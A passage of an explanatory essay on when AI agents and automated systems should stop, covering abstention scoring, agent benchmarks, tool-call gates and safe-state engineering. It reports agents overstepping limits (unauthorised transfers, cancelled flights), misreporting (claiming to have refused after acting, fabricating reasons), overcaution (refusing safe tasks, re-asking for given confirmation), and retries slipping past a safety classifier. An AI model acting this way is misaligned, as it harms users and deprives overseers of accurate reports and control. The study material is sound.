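El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked when a system can guarantee zero errors and still answer some cases. They studied noise-free problems, in which one rule from a known collection is always right. Their strategy keeps every rule that fits the training examples and answers only when all of those rules agree. The correct rule is always among them, so the answer cannot be wrong. For a finite collection, the strategy has a guaranteed upper limit on the share of cases it rejects, and that limit shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples.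 For an infinite collection, there is no such guarantee in general. Even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, they found a distribution of cases on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must reject everything, so a system held to that standard could never act.

Some designers set a maximum risk and look for the highest coverage within that limit, rather than assigning a penalty to stopping. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) built a version for neural networks in which the user chooses the risk level and the classifier rejects enough cases to stay within it with high probability.

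A cap on risk still implies a cost per stop. If the company caps the risk at 1% and treats all invoices within a group alike, the gate passes the 2% group and blocks the 12% group. That choice makes sense only if C is between 1 and 11, or between about £42 and £470 per stop. A manager who has never considered the cost of a blocked invoice could check whether that range seems reasonable. The cap also limits only the average risk, so the 2% payments pass because safer ones offset them.

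### Combining several checks

How adding checks affects the trade-off depends on how many of them must approve. Suppose the company has three independent checks, each of which blocks 5% of genuine invoices and passes 10% of forged ones. If all three must approve, the company blocks 14.3% of genuine invoices (1 − 0.95³) and passes 0.1% of forged ones (0.1³).

The table also gives the loss per 10,000 invoices compared with a perfect gate, for C = 9. A false block loses B + C = 10 units, and a false pass loses H − C = 90.

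| Approvals needed | False blocks | False passes | Loss if 1 in 100 is forged | Loss if 1 in 1,000 is forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 14.3% | 0.1% | 14,130 | 14,250 |
| Any two | 0.7% | 2.8% | 970 | 750 |
| Any one | 0.01% | 27.1% | 2,450 | 260 |

The strictest rule is the most expensive in both cases because it blocks one in seven genuine invoices, and nearly all the invoices are genuine. If half the invoices were forged, it would be the cheapest. When forgeries are very rare, even the rule that passes 27% of them can be the best choice. Requiring approval from two of three checks makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single check, though the company has to pay for all three.

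All of these figures depend on the checks failing independently. If the checks always made the same mistakes, every rule would give 5% false blocks and 10% false passes, and two of the checks would be redundant. Lin and colleagues similarly point out that when groups of AI agents vote, perfectly correlated votes count as only one vote.

Partial correlation can do almost as much damage to a strict gate. Suppose each check passes 10% of forgeries overall. If 5% of forgeries fool every check and the checks err independently on the rest, requiring all three approvals lets through about 5% of forgeries, roughly fifty times the 0.1% in the table. Correlated errors on genuine invoices, however, reduce false blocks under this rule, because the checks tend to block the same invoices. The company might get more from one check that uses different information, such as a phone call to the supplier, than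 from two more models that read the same document. Evaluators that see each other's verdicts can also lose their independence, since one confident mistake may spread to the rest.

### False blocks over a long task

An agent may need the gate's approval many times in one task. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false block, the chance of completing 50 steps without one is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

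or about 60%. At the 0.4% rate of Claude Code's classifier, about 82% of tasks with 50 checked actions would finish without a false block, but only 45% of those with 200.

Lin and colleagues give the general formula. If λₜ is the probability that step t fails when all earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of completing T steps is

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T).

This becomes (1 − λ)ᵀ if the probability is the same at every step. The formula holds even when the steps depend on each other, but only with these conditional probabilities; multiplying the steps' overall success rates can give the wrong answer. In an example from Lin and colleagues, two steps each succeed half the time, so multiplying gives one quarter. But if one coin toss decides both steps, the chance that both succeed is one half when both succeed on heads, and zero when one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

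False blocks probably cluster within certain tasks. An unfamiliar supplier might trigger a block at every step of one task but none in the others, so more than 60% of tasks would finish without a false block. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern for ordinary step errors in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out tasks through text commands. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the success rates of the individual steps underestimated the agents' chance of having made no errors so far.

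Allowing a retry reduces the damage from false blocks. If the second verdict is independent of the first, a 1% false-block rate leaves only 0.01% of steps blocked twice in a row, and the chance of completing 50 steps without a double block rises to 99.5%. But a retry also gives a dangerous action another chance to pass. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, which is the rate for dangerous actions in Claude Code, an agent that kept trying would succeed within its three permitted attempts about 43% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a classifier will often give similar commands the same verdict.

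### Scoring agents for stopping

Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or no answer. In the formula, B is 1 and H and C are 0, so the threshold is 100% and guessing is always worthwhile. Developers who train or select models by such scores reward them for never abstaining.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed stating a confidence target t in the question, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for a target of 90%. Answering is then worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds t. The invoice example, if stopping carries no penalty, corresponds to a target of 99%.

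Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives abstention its own score, which can be positive. If the scores for right, wrong and abstained answers are R₁, R₂ and R₃, a model should answer when its confidence exceeds

(R₃ − R₂) / (R₁ − R₂).

With scores of B, −H and −C, this is the earlier rule stated in terms of the chance of being right. Adding the same amount to all three scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change the ranking of models, so the required confidence alone describes the scoring scheme. Ravikumar recommends publishing rankings across a range of required confidence levels, so that users can choose the one that fits how bad stopping and acting wrongly would be for them.

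Ravikumar rescored published results for eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored −5.4, and a system that always abstained would have come first with 0. At this penalty, a system beats constant abstention only if it gets more than 50% of the questions it answers right, and o1-preview got 47% right. Constant abstention wins because the test doesn't penalize abstaining, but a user who needed an answer would not accept it. Ravikumar limits the scoring proposal to questions with discrete answers and leaves tasks with many steps as an open problem, so it does not yet cover much of what agents do.

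In *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) penalised incorrect calls by agents that call software functions. Their score subtracts incorrect calls from correct ones and divides by the total, so an abstention counts as zero. They built a filter that asks an agent for the same function call several times and measures how much the responses vary. If the variation suggests the call is probably wrong, the filter replaces it with "I don't know". They set the filter's threshold by maximising the score on training data, since a lax filter lets too many errors through and a strict one discards too many correct calls.

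With the full set of signals, the filter raised the score of a small Llama model from 0.342 to 0.541 on a large set of synthetic tasks, and from 0.710 to 0.743 on simple Python functions. On Java functions the score rose from −0.100 to −0.010, slightly below the zero that the agent would have earned by always abstaining. The score penalizes a wrong call as much as it rewards a right one, which implies acting whenever a call is more than 50% likely to be right. A payments gate tuned this way would approve an invoice with a 49% chance of being forged. Broecker and colleagues say that users can change the penalty for wrong calls, and a payments company would need to raise it.

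Other work tests whether a model can adjust to different penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) asks models to state their confidence and then answer or abstain under varying penalties, to compare their decisions with their stated confidence. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains one model to follow whatever confidence target the user puts in the prompt. Most earlier training methods used one fixed penalty, so their models could not become more cautious for a user with more to lose.

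### When the risk of error is not enough

A threshold on risk is the best rule only under a monotonicity condition: as risk rises, the advantage of stopping over acting must also rise. In the basic formula, that advantage is

p(B + H) − (B + C),

which increases steadily with p. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves that a threshold is also optimal for an agent that decides step by step whether to ask for help, although the threshold can differ between steps. In that model, asking costs the same in every case.

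Real fallbacks do not help equally in every case. Lin and colleagues describe research on learning to defer, in which a system refers a case only when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Suppose a clerk approves every genuine invoice and catches a share k of the forged ones, and each review costs c. Then asking the clerk is worthwhile when

p > c / (kH).

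With H = 99 and c = 1, the threshold is about 1% for a clerk who catches every forgery. The threshold rises to 7.4% for a clerk who catches only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. The company should consult the weaker clerk less often, because that clerk's review prevents less harm. If k varies between invoices, the right decision can differ for two payments with the same risk.

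The timing of a stop also matters. Lin and colleagues point out that opening the wrong file is easy to reverse, while sending an email to the wrong person may not be. A rising risk score might trigger a stop only after the irreversible step, when a person can no longer do much about it.

An intervention can also spoil a task that was going well. If it rescues a share r of the runs that would have failed and disrupts a share d of those that would have succeeded, it increases the number of successes only when

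pr > (1 − p)d.

If intervening rescues 20% of the runs that would have failed (r) and disrupts 10% of those that would have succeeded (d), more than a third of runs must be heading for failure before it helps more than it harms. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that interventions by an AI critic consistently harmed agents that usually succeeded and improved agents that usually failed by only about one to three percentage points. It recommends estimating recovery and disruption in a small pilot before deploying a critic.

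Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how far decisions based on a risk threshold can fall short of the best available ones. They replayed ALFWorld tasks to the same point several times and tried each option from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or quitting. Among cases with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them. Correcting the probabilities did not help, because it changed their values but not their order. For one confidence score, the correction cut the average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the quality of the decisions unchanged.

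Zhang and colleagues improved handover decisions by training the predictor to estimate the value of a handover instead of the chance of failure. With the same inputs and type of model, the average loss compared with the best available choice fell from 0.513 to 0.094. The gains were much smaller on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was only a second attempt by the same model.

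They then trained a controller on the results of these interventions and tested it on 300 new tasks, which it could hand over to the stronger model GPT-5.4. It handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%, while a controller based on failure risk handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. Handing over every task gave a success rate of only 40%. The test scored a success as 1, a failure as −1 and quitting as 0, with small penalties for handovers and steps. The better controller scored only 0.030 points higher than a policy of quitting every task at the first decision, though even a small penalty for quitting would have widened the gap.

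## Do AI agents stop when they should?

Stopping protects people only if the system stops in the right cases. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) argued in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* that language-model agents become safer when they quit selectively, and several research groups have since measured how selective current agents are. Most of the agents they tested went ahead too often, and some of those also refused harmless tasks. External gates prevented many of the wrong actions, but the resulting loss of completed work ranged from negligible to severe.

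### Guessing instead of stopping

The simplest test is to ask a model a question that has no good answer and see whether it abstains, meaning that it declines to answer. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues assembled such questions from 20 datasets into a benchmark called AbstentionBench. According to *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark contains about 35,000 unanswerable questions, and neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solved the problem of models answering when they should abstain. Fine-tuning for reasoning, which trains a model to work through problems at length, made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. Ravikumar notes that the decline appeared even in subjects that the reasoning training had covered. However, the average comes from only two pairs of models, so the effect could differ in others.

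Ravikumar attributes the drop to training that, like the benchmarks described earlier, does not reward models for declining to answer. The habit of always answering can carry over to tool use. Ravikumar describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training models on mathematics problems, without tools, made them more likely to invent tool calls when no suitable tool was available.

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, found a similar tendency in models that plan a robot's actions from a camera image. They generated 6,069 instructions for 1,250 images, and every instruction had a flaw that should stop the robot. For example, an instruction might mention a rubber duck that isn't there or ask for a keyboard to go inside a cup. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions, and the worst, Qwen 3.5 27B, on 9.2%. Gemini Robotics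 ER 1.6 Preview, a model specialised for robots, abstained on 16.5%. Within the GPT 5.4 family, model size had little effect on the abstention rate, and higher reasoning effort lowered it.

Yeke and colleagues also used an AI model to group the responses in which GPT 5.4 failed to abstain. These were the ten largest groups:

| Failure type | Responses | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary target selection | 964 | Picked one of several possible targets |
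| Overconfident grounding | 702 | Treated an uncertain object as visually confirmed |
| Invented target | 430 | Made up an object or location |
| Search and act | 287 | Planned a search and assumed it would succeed |
| Tactile workaround | 188 | Planned to squeeze or lift an object to learn something it had no sensor for |
| Conflict workaround | 180 | Turned contradictory instructions into an ordinary plan |
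| Indirect workaround | 137 | Used another object to get round a ban on contact |
| Unsupported state assumption | 134 | Assumed a condition it had not verified |
| Overconfident action | 124 | Assumed the task was feasible and committed to a plan |
| Objectivized preference | 110 | Treated "favorite" or "ugliest" as a visible property |

In the first four types, which account for nearly three-quarters of these responses, the instruction did not fully specify a target and the model chose one itself.

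Some of these guesses may be reasonable. The six models abstained 41.3% of the time when the requested object was missing but only 2.6% of the time when several objects fitted the description. If someone asks for "the wooden block" and the robot moves the wrong one, the person can usually correct it in seconds, so guessing may be better than asking. The benchmark counts every such guess as a failure, so its scores probably overstate how often the models behaved badly. A similar guess would be serious if an agent had to choose which of two suppliers with similar names to pay.

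### Stopping too late

An agent can also recognise a problem only after it has done damage. In *Agentic Abstention*, Luo, Wen and Wang (2026) studied whether agents stop when a task is infeasible, contradictory or missing information they cannot recover. They adapted existing tests, including a simulated web shop and a set of command-line tasks, so that some tasks could not be completed. They distinguished between agents that stopped as soon as the problem was apparent, those that stopped after unnecessary steps, and those that never stopped within their allotted number of steps. A late stop in a web shop may waste only a few searches, but in a test by Liu and colleagues, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

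Liu and colleagues' benchmark, AgentAbstain, contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair are nearly identical, except that one has a single added problem, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree. The agent should complete the sound task and, on the flawed one, either refuse or ask for clarification. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random, ignoring the content, cannot score above 25%.

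Seventeen models attempted each task once. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 59.5% of pairs correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%, while the average was 45.7%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the sound tasks and 59.1% of the flawed ones. If success on one were unrelated to success on the other, they would pass about

0.806 × 0.591 ≈ 47.6%

of the pairs, which is close to the actual average. Knowing that an agent could do a task therefore said almost nothing about whether it would stop when the task was flawed.

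The models passed 67% of pairs when the flaw was a missing tool but only 28% when it was conflicting evidence. They were hardly more careful when a task involved changing something, refusing 63.0% of those flawed tasks and 62.0% of the flawed tasks that asked only for information.

Liu and colleagues divided the models' behaviour on flawed tasks into four outcomes:

- In 59.9% of runs, the agent took no critical action and clearly refused or asked for clarification.
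- In 17.8%, it took no critical action but did not explain that it had stopped.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead without refusing.
- In 2.6%, or 115 runs, it acted and then claimed to have refused.

The silent stops did no direct harm, but a user might keep waiting for work the agent had stopped doing. The false refusals are more dangerous because the user has no reason to look for damage. At the payments company, the clerk would read that the agent had declined a suspicious invoice, even though the money had already been sent.

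Many agents failed to stop even though they had the information they needed. When the problem became visible only during the task, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already received a tool result that revealed it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing. In another task, three models tried to send $5 million. The transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money, so counting only completed transfers would make those three runs look safe.

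### Asking the right question

Refusing is often a poor response to a missing detail that a person could supply in one sentence. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for such details. They took 150 database tasks and 150 programming tasks and introduced three to five gaps into each by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. The agent could question a simulated human, who answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

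| | Database tasks: full information | Database tasks: agent must ask | Programming tasks: full information | Programming tasks: agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These drops make the agents' judgement at each gap look worse than it was, because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of the gaps. If it had the same, independent chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all four gaps in a task about 14% of the time (0.612⁴). With three attempts, it would succeed at least once in about 36% of tasks, close to the 39.3% in the table.

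Trinh and colleagues also scored the questions themselves, so that agents could not do well by asking about everything. If P is the share of an agent's questions that target a real gap and R is the share of gaps it resolves, the score is

2PR / (P + R).

If an agent asks 50 questions, of which only four are relevant, and resolves four of five gaps, its precision is 8% and its recall is 80%, which gives a score of about 14.5%. The best score in the study was 57.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6 on database tasks.

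The GPT models seldom asked for help and usually carried on with wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at detecting trouble but often did not act on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, it submitted an answer even though its reasoning included an acknowledgment that it was stuck.

Training can improve this. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, it asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and vice versa.

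Newer models probably do better too. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark with a score of 79.67, followed by MuseSpark 1.3 with 66.89 and GPT 6 Astra with 65.32. The leaderboard may use a different measure from the table above, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Why a low completion rate does not show caution

An agent that finishes few tasks could be stopping in the wrong places, even if it seems cautious. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones, set in human resources and computer infrastructure. In each hazardous scenario, the agent still needed information, confirmation of the system's current state, or permission before acting. In the safe scenarios, it had everything it needed, so the correct choice was to go ahead.

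Two of the models, running without any policy on when to stop, had nearly the same overall rate of going ahead:

| | Went ahead in hazardous scenarios | Completed safe scenarios | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 of 120 | 7 of 24 | 53 of 144 (37%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38 of 120 | 17 of 24 | 55 of 144 (38%) |

These counts treat the agent as having gone ahead in every hazardous scenario it did not block. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead in more of the hazardous scenarios than the other model and completed fewer than half as many safe ones, although the two look equally cautious from the totals alone. Most of its extra stops were on work it should have done.

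Completion scores can mislead in other ways. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that graders for web agents gave a zero both to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card details. They also cite a test of τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that deal with users, in which an agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, higher than GPT-4o. An evaluation needs to report separately how many hazardous actions an agent stopped and how many safe tasks it completed.

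### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest way to make an agent stop more often is to tell it to. Yeke and colleagues added instructions and examples about abstaining to the prompts of two models. On a subset of 1,000 flawed instructions, abstention rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT 5.4 Mini. However, the benchmark contained no instructions that the robot should have carried out. A robot that refused everything would have scored 100%, so these results don't show whether the models got better at telling flawed instructions from valid ones or just refused more.

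*Designing for Doubt* does include safe tasks. It compares a prompt containing a safety policy with a checkpoint that examines each tool call before it runs. Each cell below shows the share of hazardous scenarios stopped, then the number of safe tasks completed out of 24.

| | No policy | Prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3%; 19 | 83.3%; 1 | 90.0%; 22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3%; 17 | 77.5%; 19 | 90.0%; 20 |
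| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8%; 22 | 63.3%; 20 | 87.5%; 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2%; 6 | 75.8%; 1 | 90.8%; 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7%; 7 | 75.8%; 2 | 90.0%; 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0%; 11 | 81.7%; 15 | 90.8%; 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2%; 13 | 77.5%; 16 | 88.3%; 20 |

The prompt led every model to stop more hazards, but it left GPT-4o doing almost no useful work. According to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, some models kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. GPT-5.4-mini and the two Gemini models became both safer and more useful. A company could not have predicted from the prompt's wording which result it would get, so it would have to test the prompt on its own agent, including on safe tasks.

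### What an external gate adds and costs

The checkpoint in *Designing for Doubt* first checks that a tool call includes all the required information. It then checks the state of the system, retrying up to five times. Finally, a separate model reads the conversation and decides whether the user authorised the action. Like the classifier in Claude Code, that model does not receive the agent's reasoning.

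With the checkpoint, every model stopped between 87.5% and 90.8% of the hazards and completed at least 18 of the 24 safe tasks. Only Llama 3.1 8B completed fewer safe tasks than it had with no policy. The best completion result, 22 of 24 safe tasks, is consistent with a true rate of about 73% to 99%. The 144 scenarios are also less varied than they may appear, because an AI model expanded them from only 24 human-written originals.

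The checkpoint alone probably doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 completed 19 safe tasks instead of 7, because a checkpoint cannot make an agent act. The three conditions used different system prompts, and the prompt for the checkpoint may have encouraged the agents to attempt more. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that uses the same prompt with and without the checkpoint.

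*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu et al., 2026) tested gates on office tasks such as managing calendars and answering customers. Its three guardrails check for invalid arguments, skipped steps and unnecessary calls. If a guardrail finds a problem, the agent receives an explanation and can retry. If the problem persists after two retries, the system blocks the call and alerts a human.

Without the guardrails, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 of 580 scenarios. The guardrails turned 30 of the 151 failures into passes and 2 of the passes into failures, raising the success rate from 74% to about 79%. By the rule for interventions in the previous section, guardrails that fix failures and break passes at these rates would raise the success rate of any agent that fails more than about 2.3% of its tasks. Safety instructions in the system prompt changed the scores of the three strongest models by less than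 half a percentage point.

This result may overstate how well the guardrails work. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated the scenarios, ran the guardrails and graded the agents. A guardrail may more easily identify a missing step when the model behind it also helped define which steps were necessary. Seven of the eight authors work for Vectara, whose agent platform is one of the three in the benchmark, although the guardrail test used a different platform.

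The benchmark also shows a weakness in simple gates. The strongest models most often failed by leaving out a required tool call, for example by creating a calendar event without checking for conflicts. A gate that checks only whether a proposed call is valid would let the new event through. The invoice gate has the same weakness if it checks the account number but not whether the agent looked for an earlier payment of the same invoice.

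In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a stricter gate for τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail, airline and telecoms customers. They wrote 45 rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For example, an agent may exchange an order only if the order belongs to the customer and the customer has confirmed that exact exchange. If the evidence for a rule is missing or malformed, the gate fails closed, blocking the call. The researchers proved that the gate allows a call only when the written policy permits it, but not that the policy includes every rule it should or that the gate receives accurate information.

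They tested five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters:

| | No gate | Gate that only refuses | Gate that explains its refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Conversations flagged by an AI judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The judge used the benchmark's full written policy, including parts the Lean rules did not cover. But the judge was also one of the models being tested and made mistakes, so its figures are approximate.

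The bare gate reduced task completion by 3.8 percentage points, or about 53 tasks across the 1,390 conversations in each condition. The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 conversations, so the company would lose nearly two completed tasks for each conversation it protected. That could be worthwhile if a forbidden call emptied a customer's account, but probably not if it caused a small error that staff could easily reverse. When refusals included an explanation, the loss fell to about 25 tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

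When a refusal included an explanation, agents met the missing requirement and successfully repeated the action in 9.1% of cases, up from 5.5% without one. The rate remained low partly because no correction could have made some of the actions right.

Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for a permitted version of a blocked call, such as a refund sent to the original payment method. It found one for 88 of the 252 calls whose only problem was an incorrect value. They ran the program after the conversations had ended, so they could not measure whether it would have helped the agents finish more tasks.

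How much a gate interferes with harmless tasks depends heavily on its policy. On DTap, a benchmark of attempts to manipulate agents, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required a change. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, agents still completed about 75% of them, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

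A gate on tool calls also does not check the agent's replies. Some attacks in the customer-service and travel tasks aimed to put harmful content in those replies. They succeeded in 30.2% of conversations with the gate and 41.0% without it.

A checkpoint can also record why an action stopped. In *Designing for Doubt*, every time the checkpoint blocked an action, it named the condition the agent had failed to meet. Without the checkpoint, Llama 3.1 8B gave a specific reason for only 49.2% of its refusals. Even a specific reason may be false. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) found that agents using GPT-4o sometimes fabricated reasons for not acting, so every stop needs a record that does not depend on the agent's account.

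## When is stopping safe in itself?

An agent can cause harm by stopping, even at the right moment, so safety engineers look at the state a stop leaves the system in. A stop is safe only if that state is safe. If no safe state is within reach, designers have to make the system fail-operational, so that it keeps providing the function people need after a fault.

Time partly determines whether a safe state is within reach. Suppose a fault will cause harm after a time T unless something intervenes. Stopping prevents the harm only if

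time to detect the fault + time to reach the safe state < T.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses a limit of this kind, called the fault tolerant time interval. A payments agent reaches its safe state as soon as it stops sending transfers, and T may be several weeks. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 6 seconds and 90 metres to stop. It has to keep steering and braking while it stops, so even a car that responds to every fault by stopping needs some functions that still work after the fault.

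### Aircraft on the ground and in the air

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide after a technical problem. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* attributes the order to "an abundance of caution". *Flights halted at airports across US* (Funk, 2026) reports that the problem affected communications at the 22 regional centres that direct planes between airports. Sources quoted in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) blamed a network update that caused a reboot and a crash.

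A plane parked at an airport is in a safe state. Steve Arroyo, a former airline pilot, told Funk that if controllers cannot rely on their communications, planes have to stay on the ground, because nobody may be able to reach them in the air. A plane in flight has no safe state nearby, because it cannot stop in mid-air and needs working controls, a runway and usually a controller to land. Arroyo said that the FAA did not order planes in the air to land immediately, although it had done so after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that pilots could probably still talk to controllers at airports. In 2001, the planes in the air were the possible threat, so there was a stronger case for landing them at once.

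The ground stop lasted more than four hours and was the longest nationwide stop in 25 years (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). Airlines cancelled more than 2,000 flights the next day (Associated Press, *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out*, 2026). But flights resumed, so the stop reduced the availability of air travel without causing it to collapse.

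Designers can also limit how far a system gets from a safe state. US rules require a twin-engine airliner to stay within 60 minutes' flying time, on one engine, of an adequate airport, unless regulators have approved a longer distance. If an engine fails, this limits how long the other must keep the plane in the air. Similarly, a payments company could have its agent pay invoices in small batches, so that a stop never leaves more than one batch unfinished.

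### Why an unneeded shutdown can be a hazard

Chemical plants and refineries have safety systems that shut down a process when, for example, its pressure rises too high. Engineers call an unnecessary shutdown a spurious trip, which is the industrial version of a false block.

A spurious trip interrupts production and can also be dangerous. Shutting down and restarting expose equipment to temperatures, pressures and flows that are rare in normal operation, and staff must carry out many unusual steps. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people while workers were restarting a unit after maintenance. That restart did not follow a spurious trip, but every spurious trip also requires a restart.

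Suppose a plant's safety system shuts it down unnecessarily four times a year, and one restart in 1,000 leads to a serious accident. Those shutdowns then cause 0.004 accidents a year on average. Suppose also that the plant needs the safety system once every ten years, and the system fails on one in 100 of those occasions. Those failures cause another 0.001 accidents a year. If a more sensitive setting halved the failures but doubled the unnecessary shutdowns, the total would rise from 0.005 to 0.0085 accidents a year.

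IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, uses "safe" in a narrower sense. Under it, a failure is dangerous if it prevents a safety function from working when the plant needs it, and safe if it triggers the function when the plant does not need it or makes that more likely. A fault that shuts the plant down unnecessarily (a spurious trip) is therefore a safe failure, whatever happens during the restart. This classification is based on the assumption that the shutdown itself leads to a safe state.

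The standard also uses a ratio called the safe failure fraction:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU).

Here λ_S is the rate of safe failures, λ_DD the rate of dangerous failures that built-in diagnostics detect, and λ_DU the rate of dangerous failures that they miss. A component with 80 failures of the first two kinds and 20 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours has a safe failure fraction of 80%. If a redesign adds 100 safe failures and changes nothing else, the fraction rises to 180/200, or 90%. On one of the standard's two routes, this can raise the maximum safety level allowed for a complex component without redundancy from level 1 to level 2, although the component is just as likely to fail dangerously as before. The manufacturer must also meet a separate limit on the rate or probability of dangerous failures, so adding safe failures is not enough to pass. But the ratio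 still rewards needless stops, much as a benchmark does if it penalises errors but never abstention.

IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industries, accounts for the drawbacks of stopping. It requires engineers to specify the safe state for each safety function and the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips. They must also identify states that are safe individually but hazardous together. For example, a flare can safely burn off the gas released by one unit, but several units releasing gas at once can overload it. Driverless cars have had a similar problem.

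### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, calls the safe state of a driverless car a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. The car can reach it by stopping in its current lane, leaving the flow of traffic or returning to a depot. The definition covers crash risk, but a stopped car can also do harm by blocking an ambulance.

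A car that stops in its lane needs little information about its surroundings, but it may leave its passengers in fast traffic. Pulling over usually gets them out of traffic, but the car has to keep moving for longer and correctly detect what is beside, behind and underneath it.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over. It dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

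California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that the cars would stay stopped after a collision like this one.

The car was already in the best available state when it first stopped, but it then moved again in a manoeuvre intended to reduce risk. The choice of manoeuvre depended on the same software that had assessed the crash incorrectly. A fallback that relies on such an assessment can fail when the assessment is wrong. When the software cannot clearly interpret a collision, staying still is probably the better default, at least until a person can look under the car.

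### When hundreds of cars wait at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's public utilities regulator that 829 of its driverless cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. This check is a gate with a human evaluator, and it fails closed because the car waits for the worker's answer.

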